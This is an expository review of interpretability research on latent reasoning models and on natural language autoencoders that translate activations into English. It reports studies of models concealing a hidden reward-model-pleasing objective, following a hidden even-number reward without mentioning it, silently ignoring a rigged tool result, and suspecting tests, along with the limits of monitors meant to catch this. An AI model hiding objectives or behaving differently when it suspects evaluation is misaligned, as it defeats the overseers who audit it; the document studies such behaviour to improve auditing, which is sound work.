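Most language models that reason write their steps down and read them back. A latent reasoning model instead feeds its own activations back in as input and writes only the answer. Pochinkov and Darmawan proposed SONAR as a sandbox for neuralese, and latent reasoning models are a real case of it. These models learn from problems with worked solutions, so researchers can check whether the steps of a solution appear in the activations, much as *ParaScopes* compared activations with the paragraph that a model wrote next.

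### How Coconut and CODI learn from written steps

An ordinary language model converts its final-layer activation into a probability for every token, picks one and takes that token's embedding as its next input. Coconut, the best-known latent reasoning model, skips the choice of a token and uses the activation itself as the next input. CODI first passes the activation through a small trained network. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, describe both designs with

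$$h_t = F\left(E(x), e_1, \ldots, e_t\right), \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t).$$

Here $E(x)$ is the embedded question, $F$ gives the transformer's final-layer activation at the last position, and $g$ is the small network in CODI and the identity function in Coconut. Each $h_t$ is a latent. After a fixed number of rounds, often six, a special token switches the model back to generating text.

In one test problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 minutes to finish a sudoku, and the task is to find how long 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus took her. The worked solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70.

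Coconut starts as a model that writes out step-by-step solutions. In the first training stage, latents replace "10 × 3 = 30" and the model writes the rest. Each later stage replaces another step, until the model writes only the answer, "70". The loss covers only the written tokens, so it doesn't directly require any latent to represent 30.

CODI learns both ways of reasoning at once, by minimising

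$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{written}} + \delta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distil}}.$$

The first two terms penalise errors when the model reasons in latents and when it reasons in writing. The third penalises differences between the two versions' activations at one key token, so the latent version learns to reach a similar state without writing the steps. Neither method assigns a particular step to a particular latent.

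### Answers that don't need the latents

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, studied Coconut and CODI versions of two small models, GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B, with six latents per problem. Their arithmetic problems came from GSM8k-Aug, a set of school maths problems with solutions of one to eight equations. They also used two datasets of logic problems about invented categories, PrOntoQA and ProsQA. In a typical ProsQA solution, Tom is a bompus, every bompus is a wumpus and every wumpus is a zhorpus, so Tom is a zhorpus.

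Coconut's GPT-2 version answered 98.0% of ProsQA questions correctly, compared with 74.2% for a GPT-2 that writes out its reasoning and 76.0% for one that answers immediately. Hao and colleagues, who introduced Coconut, suggested that a latent can hold several candidate paths at once, which would let the model search them in parallel.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested whether the models need their latents by ending the latent phase early and forcing an answer. For the models that reason in writing, they removed whole steps. The table gives the average share of its reasoning that each model needed before its answer settled.

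| Model | GSM8k-Aug (%) | ProsQA (%) | PrOntoQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, written steps | 99.3 | 97.7 | 47.1 |
| GPT-2, Coconut | 69.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-2, CODI | 53.6 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama, written steps | 90.6 | 74.7 | 54.7 |
| Llama, Coconut | 22.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama, CODI | 37.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

On the logic problems, the latent models' answers were almost always fixed before the first latent. Stopping early also shortens the input, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran a second test that kept all six positions but replaced each latent with the average for its position. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points on the logic problems and fell by 5.8 to 31.5 points on GSM8k-Aug.

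Unlike the model that answers immediately, Coconut had seen worked solutions during training, which could explain its higher accuracy. To test this, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained new models on identical data to answer in all three ways: immediately, after latents, and after written steps. On both logic datasets, Coconut's latents now made no difference to accuracy, and CODI's changed it by at most 0.4 points, so Coconut's earlier advantage probably came from its training. PrOntoQA also doesn't require a search, because a model can solve every problem by always moving to the category with the most links to further categories and properties in the question.

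In the same control on the arithmetic dataset GSM8k-Aug, latents clearly helped only the GPT-2 version of CODI, which scored 33.7% with them and 27.8% without. The difference was at most 2.4 points in the other three models, one of which scored 2.4 points higher when answering immediately. A model can therefore depend on its latents because it was not trained to answer without them, even if it could have learned to do almost as well that way.

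### Finding the crossword solution

Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for solution steps only in GSM8k-Aug, where the models use their latents. They used the logit lens to list the tokens that each latent made most likely, and kept the top ten. For the crossword problem, the GPT-2 version of Coconut gave these numbers:

| Latent | Relevant numbers (rank) | Place in the solution |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 (2nd), 10 (3rd) | inputs to 10 × 3 |
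| Second | 30 (1st) | result of 10 × 3 |
| Third | none | |
| Fourth | 5 (2nd), 8 (3rd) | inputs to 5 × 8 |
| Fifth | 40 (1st) | result of 5 × 8 |
| Sixth | 30 (2nd) | input to 30 + 40 |
| Seventh | 70 (1st) | result of 30 + 40 |

(The model computes the seventh vector from the sixth latent but doesn't feed it back.)

Their search works backwards from the answer, 70, looking in earlier latents for 30 and 40. It finds 40 in the fifth latent, then looks further back for 5 and 8, which are both in the fourth. It traces the 30 in the second latent back to 10 and 3 in the first. Every input comes before its result, so the search counts the solution as found. It ignores the operation signs because the latents rarely decode to them.

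The numbers 3, 10, 5 and 8 are in the question, so the model could have copied them. The 30 and the 40 are better evidence because they aren't in the question.

The search found the standard solution for 54% of the problems that this model answered correctly. Accepting other valid solutions raised this to 65%, and letting inputs come straight from the question raised it to 93%. The Llama version of Coconut and both CODI models mostly stored results without their inputs. For these models, the search succeeded in 65% to 71% of cases when inputs could come from the question, but in only 8% to 17% when the inputs had to be in the latents.

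Longer solutions were harder to find. When inputs from the question were allowed, the share of solutions found in the GPT-2 version of Coconut fell from 99% for two-step solutions to 38% for five-step ones. Some failures occur because the standard solution uses different steps from the model's. In a problem about three people's crabs, the standard solution adds 36 and 40 to get 76, then adds 46. The model seems to have added all three numbers at once, so 76 never appeared.

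### Steps found by chance

A search through ten tokens at each of several positions can also succeed by accident. Suppose that any given number has a 5% chance of being in a latent's top ten for no good reason. The chance that it appears in at least one of six latents is

$$1 - 0.95^6 \approx 0.26.$$

If two intermediate results were independent, both would appear about 7% of the time. With five acceptable solutions, at least one solution would appear in about 30% of problems.

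To check whether the top-ten lists would contain any solution by chance, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched them for solutions to other problems with the same number of steps. They used five such solutions per problem, the median number of valid solutions, and found at least one in only 2% to 8% of cases. The lists therefore rarely contain a solution by chance.

However, the test was harder for borrowed solutions to pass. When the model answers correctly, the real solution's final number is at the answer position by definition, and its first inputs are in the question. Neither is usually true of a borrowed solution. A stricter control would combine the question's own numbers in the wrong way, such as 10 × 8 = 80 and 5 × 3 = 15, and count how often 80 and 15 appear in the latents.

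A similar problem affects the comparison between right and wrong answers. When the models answered wrongly, the search found a correct solution in 24% to 36% of cases. But the search requires the correct answer to be in the top ten at the answer position, which was true for only about half of the wrong answers. Some of the gap between right and wrong answers therefore comes from this requirement.

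These wrong answers also show that a model can represent a correct solution without following it. In one problem, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100. The question is how much she had at the start. The latents contained 40, and the correct answer, 60, ranked sixth at the answer position, so the search found the correct solution. The model answered 140, apparently because it added 40 to 100.

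### Checking steps without a known solution

Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method doesn't need a worked solution. It takes the highest-ranked whole number in each latent and lists the calculations that could have produced it from the question's numbers, earlier results or numbers in a preceding latent. It then changes numbers in the question and checks whether the latent changes as each calculation predicts.

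In one problem, Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer, and people have given out 10 times as many medals as the two have together. The third latent in the Llama version of CODI decoded to 17, which could be 22 − 5 or 5 + 22 − 10. Changing 22 to 23 changed the decoded value to 18, which fits both calculations. Changing 5 to 6 changed it to 16, which fits only 22 − 5. Changing 10 to 20 left it at 17, whereas 5 + 22 − 10 would become 7. The correct calculation, 22 − 5, passed all three tests, and the other passed only the first.

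The method then links the verified steps into a chain, working back from the final answer. It was applied to 460 problems whose numbers are all different and each fit into one token. For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, it verified a complete chain in 93% of correctly answered problems when each step had to pass at least one of three tests, 84% when it had to pass two, and 67% when it had to pass all three. The one-test standard is too lenient, because the wrong calculation for Izzy's medals would meet it. The three-test standard may be too strict, because a model can make an arithmetic mistake on a changed question. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for problems the model answered incorrectly.

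A stricter test is to change the question and check whether the decoded number changes to match. This protects against chance much better than searching for a known solution, because a number that matched by accident would not keep changing to the right value. But it tests only what the latent contains, not whether the model uses it. Changing the question also changes everything else the model computes, so the answer could depend on a second copy of the result instead of the one in the latent. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore don't claim that the models use the chains they found. To test whether they do, researchers have to change the latents and keep the question the same.

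### Comparing Coconut with models that have no feedback

Aswal and colleagues tested whether readable steps depend on feeding activations back into the model. They trained a control through the same stages as Coconut, but replaced the latents with learned tokens that are the same for every question. On arithmetic, the activations at these tokens decoded to intermediate results more often than CODI's did. On ProsQA, the control's activations showed the same apparent signs of parallel search as Coconut's.

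A position after the question can attend to the question, so the control can compute 30 there without any feedback. The control's readable steps therefore show that decoding alone can't establish what the feedback contributes, but they aren't evidence that Coconut ignores its own latents.

Aswal and colleagues then removed the latents, or the learned tokens, from models based on GPT-2. The last row shows a version of Coconut whose training also included examples from other stages throughout.

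| Model | ProsQA (%) | Latents removed (%) | Arithmetic (%) | Latents removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Learned tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |

The results for Coconut and CODI agree with those of Dilgren and Wiegreffe in that the latents matter for arithmetic but hardly at all for logic. However, removing the latents improved the mixed-stage model's arithmetic. The model may have gone back to writing out its steps, as it was trained to do in the early stages. That could explain the improvement, because the model trained only on written steps scored 41.9%.

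Removal can't show whether a model uses its latents when they are present, because it may have another way to reach the answer. Aswal and colleagues therefore ran the model on a different question and restored only the original latents. They measured recovery as

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{restored}}}{D_{\text{changed}}},$$

where $D$ is the distance between the model's output probabilities and those for the original question, with and without the restored latents. A score of 1 means that the latents brought back the original output completely. On arithmetic, restoring all the latents together worked better in Coconut and CODI than restoring the question. On ProsQA it had no effect.

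This is good evidence that the model uses the latents as a group, but it doesn't show that the answer depends on a particular step. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, came closer to showing this by using tasks with only one valid chain of intermediate states. They corrupted the first step in CODI and then restored accuracy by patching clean activations into the latent positions. The latents therefore carried the first intermediate state, and the model used it. On tasks with seven or nine steps, CODI's latents held mainly the late states, so a search for the full chain would fail even if the model used every state it stored.

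### Placeholders or faithful encodings?

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) conclude that Coconut's latents are placeholders. They trained Coconut versions of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and swapped latents between multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3 8B, the swap changed 17.9% of the answers, and accuracy went from 60.9% to 61.0%. Swapping written reasoning changed 52.8% of the answers and reduced accuracy from 62.8% to 43.4%.

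However, these models were trained on PrOntoQA, where Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that Coconut doesn't need its latents, so they may never have needed to use theirs. The swaps show that these four models made little use of their latents, but this is weak evidence about models trained on arithmetic.

Zhang and colleagues also trained Coconut on questions preceded by passages that hinted at the correct answer. Its accuracy was close to 100% with hints, 13% without them and almost zero when they pointed to a wrong answer. Errors caused by the hints jumped in the second round of training, when latents first replaced written steps. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the latents, but by then the model had also trained on the hints for longer. Comparing it with a model trained for just as long on written steps would separate the two explanations.

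Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, conclude the opposite, that latents are compressed, faithful encodings of the reasoning steps. They trained a linear map from the latents to the activations of a model that writes out the same steps. The map's output had a much higher cosine similarity to those activations than the unmapped latents did. But as with the map in *ParaScopes*, the match could come from the question's topic or numbers. A second map trained on the question alone would show how much the latents add.

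The results of Chang and colleagues' interventions look surprisingly similar to those of Zhang and colleagues. Removing every latent changed only 10.7% of the answers. Replacing the latents with those from another problem changed 2.5%, while replacing written reasoning changed 95.0%. Chang and colleagues still conclude that the latents transfer reasoning plans, because 48.3% of the latent replacements shifted the model towards the other problem's answer, compared with 30.0% for text. If this is the share of cases in which that answer became more probable, replacing latents that have no real effect would give about 50%.

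Editing an early latent changed up to 24.1% of the answers. The most effective edit moved the latent in the direction that made the correct answer more probable. This shows that the model can respond to that latent, but the edit itself supplied information about the answer, so the latent may not have carried it beforehand.

The two papers thus disagree more about how to interpret the results than about the results themselves. In both, swapping in latents from other problems barely changes the answers, even when the latents are highly similar to written steps.

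### Replacing latents with zeros

In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) replaced one latent at a time with zeros and found more signs that models use their latents. On arithmetic, this changed 10% to 20% of answers or more in several models, and the effect depended on which latent they replaced. On commonsense questions, it mostly changed fewer than 10%.

They also measured how early each model could give the correct answer. They stopped the model after each latent and counted the share of problems it had answered correctly at that point or earlier. On arithmetic, this share often kept rising until the sixth latent. But it can't fall, because a problem still counts as solved if the model later changes to a wrong answer. Each extra latent gives the model another attempt, so some of the rise may be luck. Dilgren and Wiegreffe avoided this by requiring the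 answer to stay the same.

A latent often influenced a later one but skipped those in between, whereas a written step mostly affected the next step. Such skips can be consistent with a worked solution. In the crossword problem, for example, 30 should affect 70 but needn't affect 40.

Zeros are a poor replacement, as a chess experiment shows. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to replace parts of its written chess analysis with four latents, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded good legal moves. He tested the model before and after this last stage by changing the latents in several ways:

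| Latents | Legal moves before (%) | Legal moves after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 48 | 58 |
| One average vector for every board | 48 | 58 |
| Random vectors of the same length | 48 | 60 |
| Removed | 44 | 57 |
| Replaced with padding tokens | 39 | 53 |
| Replaced with zeros | 1 | 9 |

Kshirsagar's model failed when zeros replaced the latents, but it worked just as well with the average vector, which contains no information about the board. The model probably fails on zeros because it never saw such an input in training. Some of the changed answers that Li and colleagues counted may have the same cause. In arithmetic, however, average latents also reduced accuracy, so the evidence that latents matter there doesn't depend on the test with zeros.

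Kshirsagar found that latents from different boards had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. Two vectors that similar can still differ by about 14% of their length, and that difference could hold a lot of information about the board. He also tried decoding the latents with a variant of the logit lens, which produced mostly incoherent text. He had first tested this method on written chess analysis, where it identified the coming piece about 94% of the time. That earlier success makes the failure on latents more informative, but the latents could be in a different format from written analysis.

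His stronger evidence is that replacing the latents didn't affect legal play. Even this may not apply to models that reason entirely in latents. The chess model used latents for only the first two of its five sections of analysis and wrote the other three in text before choosing a move, so it could have used those three to work out whatever the latents lacked.

A known solution allows a more precise test. In the crossword problem, one could replace the fifth latent, which decodes to 40, with the corresponding latent from a version with 9 sudokus, which should decode to 45. If the model uses that step, it should answer 75. If it works from the question or from another copy of the result, it should still answer 70. A latent from a reworded version of the original problem would serve as a control, because it should leave the answer at 70. An unfamiliar vector might produce any wrong answer,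 but it would be unlikely to produce 75 repeatedly.

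## Natural language autoencoders as decoders for ordinary activations

The crossword problem has a worked solution, so researchers know to look for 30 and 40 in Coconut's latents. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) translates an ordinary language model's activations into English, even though they come with no such list of steps. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the method, which was developed at Anthropic. The company uses NLAs to audit its Claude models before release.

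The need for such a tool is growing as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

### From an activation to English and back

An NLA has two parts, and both start as copies of the target model, the one whose activations researchers want to interpret. The activation verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the activation reconstructor turns that text back into an activation. Neither part receives the text the target model was processing.

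The verbalizer's prompt contains a placeholder token and an instruction to describe a vector. The activation, multiplied by a constant, replaces the placeholder's embedding. The verbalizer then writes an explanation made up of four or five snippets, usually a few hundred tokens in all.

The reconstructor has only the target's first $l$ layers, where $l$ is the layer the activation came from. It takes the explanation as input inside a fixed prompt. A learned matrix and offset then convert its activation at the last token into a reconstruction of the original activation.

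Training minimises the average squared distance between the two vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $h$ is an activation scaled to length 1, $z$ is an explanation that the verbalizer $AV$ writes for it, and $AR(z)$ is the reconstruction. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares this loss with the error from always guessing the mean activation $\bar{h}$:

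$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert_2^2}$$

If guessing the mean activation gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA gives an error of 0.15, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.7. The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

### Training the two parts

An untrained verbalizer produces nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and prompted Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what came next. For a text about Korean history that broke off at "Annals of the Jos", Claude's summary included the incomplete name of the Joseon dynasty and the formal chronicle style. They then trained the verbalizer to write such summaries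 from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to predict the activation from the summary. This alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

Claude saw only the text, so its summaries are guesses about what the activation contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that an NLA whose training starts with implausible summaries can reconstruct activations nearly as well.

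Reinforcement learning follows. The verbalizer writes several explanations of each activation, and each one earns the reward

$$r(h, z) = -\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert_2^2.$$

The update makes explanations with higher rewards more likely. At the same time, the reconstructor takes a regression step to reduce its error on the same explanations. In practice the reward was the negative logarithm of the distance, which ranks explanations in the same order. A penalty for drifting from the warm-started verbalizer helps keep the text fluent. Neither the reward nor the penalty measures whether an explanation is true. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE rose.

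SONAR's encoder learned to produce vectors that its decoder could convert to text. Claude's activations developed as Claude learned to predict text and behave as an assistant, without a verbalizer involved. The verbalizer therefore had to learn to decode activations that weren't designed for it.

Unlike SONAR's, this round trip starts and ends with a vector rather than text, so there is no original explanation to compare the generated one with. The input text can't serve as the reference either, because an explanation is supposed to include what the model has inferred. Evidence that an explanation is correct therefore has to come from elsewhere.

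### Answers taken from the input

For their main quantitative tests, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose cases in which they could tell what an activation ought to contain. In one of five tasks, they mark one option in each of about 30 multiple-choice questions in a transcript. They mark either the correct answer every time or a wrong answer every time, then test whether the NLA's explanations include which pattern they used.

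Scores on the five tasks rose over training for all three Claude models, but sometimes only slightly. On a classification task, the NLA for Opus 4.6 scored 83% after the warm start and 86% after further training.

These results support claims about the input's content, but they don't show that an NLA can find anything that isn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model with the full text would probably do well on every task, and they use the scores to compare NLAs. Since an activation almost surely determines its prompt, the tasks measure how much the verbalizer reports rather than how much the activation contains.

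### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

Use claims need an intervention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it tends to follow with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's explanation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They edited this explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference gave them a steering vector:

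$$\Delta = AR(z_{\text{edited}}) - AR(z_{\text{original}}), \qquad h \rightarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

They added it only at the line break, with $\alpha$ setting the strength. The line Opus then wrote is the independent check. At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues count the steering as successful about half the time, because some lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

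The experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn words into a direction that affects the model. It is weaker evidence that the original explanation was right, because a vector that adds "mouse" and subtracts "rabbit" might change the ending even if the activation at the line break contained no plan.

A stricter test is to replace the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited explanation. On Opus, this didn't change the rhyme. On Haiku 3.5, it consistently produced "mouse" when the NLA was applied to the layer where earlier work had located the planning. These results fit Ma and Rui's finding that models differ in whether they rely on the line break for a rhyme, although the choice of layer could also explain the difference.

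A second edit changed the explanation without inserting the answer. The researchers asked Opus for a random odd number, but its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered Opus with the difference between the vectors for the edited and original versions. Opus gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector applied the same way.

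Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captures a belief about the reward. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) offer a weaker reading, in which adding the vector works like telling Opus in the prompt that even numbers bring a penalty. The result would then show that Opus responds to this content, but not that it already held a belief about rewards. The behaviour also depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

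### Answers in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the NLA's explanations suggested that the model had assumed that an English-speaking user was a native Russian speaker. References to Russian appeared in the explanations before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five transcripts, each with a different foreign language, references to that language appeared in the explanations well before the model used it, and references to other foreign languages were rare.

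The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This search was a strong check because the data existed independently of the NLA and the guess could easily have been wrong. The finding confirms the general picture of a model inferring the user's "real" language, but it doesn't confirm every statement in the explanations.

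In another case, the researchers checked the explanations against a different interpretability method. Opus had to do a sum with a tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that Opus had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to an output, showed that features for numbers ending in 91 were active before the tool call and contributed more to the answer than a feature for numbers ending in 92. Attribution graphs can also be wrong, but they don't depend on the verbalizer's English explanations.

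### Auditing the model with a hidden objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to please reward models and to conceal that objective. The planted objective is the ground truth. The auditor, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded if its report established that the model knew that its odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, exploited known errors in reward models.

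Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with no access to the model's training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. SAEs showed features for individual habits but not for the idea that connected them. The NLA supplied that idea but didn't significantly increase the number of habits the agents found.

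An NLA also helped agents that could search all of the training data. When they could search only the pretraining data, which contained invented documents about the reward models' errors, they often found those documents almost immediately and the NLA made no difference.

The NLA's own training texts contained none of the invented documents, but its verbalizer started as a copy of the model under audit, whose weights already encoded knowledge of them. When an explanation mentions reward-model errors, the verbalizer may have decoded this from the activation, or it may have decoded something related, such as chocolate, and produced the rest from its own weights. Either is useful to an auditor, but only the first supports a claim about the activation. Running the same verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 writing a chocolate recipe would help distinguish the two.

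The result also depended on the layer. The successful NLA was trained on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had found a relevant feature. The text from NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular habits but not reward models. Auditors of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know in advance which layer to use.

### Invented details

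NLA explanations often contain false statements about the input. One explanation of the rabbit couplet quoted the sentence "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which isn't in the prompt. Another, for a text about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the text didn't mention.

To study these confabulations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract claims from the explanations and check them against the input. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the text. A claim was more likely to be true if it had appeared in explanations of the preceding tokens. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to judge whether a single claim was true.

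They advise reading explanations for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur over several tokens, and confirming important findings with another method. This is sensible, but recurrence isn't independent confirmation. Neighbouring activations come from nearly the same text, and the same verbalizer decodes them all, so it can repeat a mistake.

The analysis covers only claims that can be checked against the input, which excludes claims such as "the model suspects a trick".

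### Does the model suspect a test?

Developers want to know whether a model behaves well only because it thinks they are testing it. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. It declined to blackmail him. Its written reasoning didn't mention a test, but an NLA explanation included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

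No one can observe whether Opus believed this. Its written reasoning can't be used to check the NLA, because the question is what that reasoning leaves out. Asking the model afterwards lets it reconsider the scenario, and it might not answer honestly. The researchers therefore varied conditions that should make suspicion more or less likely and checked whether the NLA's measure moved in the expected direction.

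They read 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted it as "aware" if any of the 50 explanations referred to a test. By this measure, Opus was aware in 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified (a coding benchmark), 16% of tests for destructive actions in coding, and less than 1% of ordinary conversations on Anthropic's website. Steering the model towards awareness of testing raised the measure, and steering it away lowered it. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations, though several differences were within noise.

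The absolute percentages mean little. If each token independently had a 0.6% chance of an "aware" explanation, then

$$1 - 0.994^{50} \approx 0.26,$$

so a rate of 26% could come from very few tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only for comparisons. It also missed some awareness. On the blackmail test, Opus wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA indicated, apparently because the 50 tokens rarely included the relevant passage.

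The comparisons don't show that Opus believes it is being tested. Šekrst and Geld point out that a representation of how artificial a prompt looks would respond to all three changes in the same way. Some of the examples support their objection. An explanation counted as showing awareness if it said that the text was consistent with the format of SWE-bench, but a model can recognise a format without concluding that someone is testing it. Two of 50 internal coding transcripts also counted as showing awareness, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. There is good evidence that the NLA detects something related to testing, but it doesn't show that this affects how Opus behaves.

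### Auditing tasks with an answer key

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built tests that resemble an auditor's questions but have known answers. They trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

| What the explanation should reveal | How the researchers know |
|---|---|
| A blogger's age group, a book's period or a writer's native language | Records that accompany the texts |
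| Whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer | Qwen's answers without the hint |
| That Qwen made up a fact or status | A broken tool makes the real one unavailable |
| A secret word that a model hides | The model's training |
| A concept added to the activations | The steering vector |

The hint test requires more of a verbalizer than the earlier test with marked options. Qwen sees 30 questions with the correct answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. If Qwen chooses the marked option but answers correctly without the mark, the hint caused the error. If it gives the same wrong answer with and without the mark, the hint didn't cause the error. The input doesn't show which of these happened, so a verbalizer can't pass just by describing the text.

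Qwen answered the questions about authors more accurately from NLA explanations than from the texts themselves, for almost every wording. The activations can't hold more information than the text, so the NLA must have made the information easier to use. Bazzani and Mossing treat this as knowledge that Qwen has but can't report. Some of the gain may instead come from Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose warm-start summaries could have trained the verbalizer to detect signs of an author's background.

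One modified version of the NLA received activations from 28 layers instead of one, which helped it detect secret words and concepts that were clearer in earlier layers. Another also received a weighted average of activations from earlier in the text and became better at dating books.

To reduce false claims, they trained this second version for 50 more rounds with an extra reward. Claude Opus 4.8 scored each explanation from 1 to 9 by comparing it with the text and with continuations that Qwen might write, and a score of $s$ added $0.0213\,(s-5)/4$ to the reward. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, and the only clear drawback was that the NLA detected fewer injected concepts.

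Using this reward throughout training worked badly. For a text about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary NLA invented a link to Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the reward throughout described an "academic event or presentation announcement", which is safer but vague. Even when used briefly, the reward can't directly teach an NLA to be truthful about the model's reasoning, because claims the judge can't check neither gain nor lose reward.

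### When more training stops helping

Every score in Bazzani and Mossing's main comparison rose sharply in the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. Over the next 400, reconstruction kept improving, but the NLAs got worse at estimating the dates of books and at describing how Qwen had solved a maths problem. Results for secret words and injected concepts kept improving for most of that time, but results for hints and bloggers' ages did not.

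Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the scores fall because an explanation has limited space, and training fills it with whatever best helps the reconstructor. Quoting the input is one way to help. In a side experiment, an NLA that read 12 consecutive activations copied an average of 11.2 tokens in a row from the text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no explanation, reached an FVE of 0.64, while the full NLA reached about 0.8. Much of a high FVE can therefore come from knowing the most recent words.

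The scores for hints may have stalled because the activations contain little about what Qwen would have done without the hint. But Denamganaï (2026) ran a similar test on two other models in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, and a linear probe could detect the hint's effect in activations whose NLA explanations never mentioned it. At least in those models, the verbalizer omitted information that the activations contained.

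## Whether good reconstruction makes an explanation true

An NLA can reconstruct an activation well even if its explanation makes false statements or omits something the activation contains, such as the effect of a hint. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for little besides reconstruction, so it matters whether an explanation must be true to score well.

### NLAs that start from false descriptions

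In the most direct test, a small research project in the summer of 2026 used Anthropic's published code to train several NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The project changed only the summaries by Claude that an NLA learns from during the warm start, before reinforcement learning begins. The NLA trained on ordinary summaries reached an FVE of 0.70.

For another NLA, the researchers asked Claude to write statements that were related to the text but entirely false. One text advertised a workshop on Latin American textile art, and Claude wrote that the art came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. After the warm start, this NLA had an FVE of 0.33, while the normal one had 0.61. Reinforcement learning raised it to 0.68, close to the normal NLA's final FVE.

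After reinforcement learning, the explanations from the NLA with the false start were still almost entirely false. Claude Opus 4.8 split the explanations of 1,000 new texts into claims and checked each claim against the text. The share of true claims rose from 0.08% to only 0.7% in this NLA and fell from 21% to 7.6% in the normal NLA. Reinforcement learning therefore improved the normal NLA's reconstruction but made its explanations less accurate. The two NLAs ended with almost the same FVE, although the normal NLA's share of true claims was about ten times higher.

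The researchers propose two reasons. One is that a few true statements account for most of the reconstruction. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the last words of the text correctly. The final paragraph of an explanation, which describes the last token, matters far more for reconstruction than the rest, and an NLA that learned from this paragraph alone reached an FVE of 0.67.

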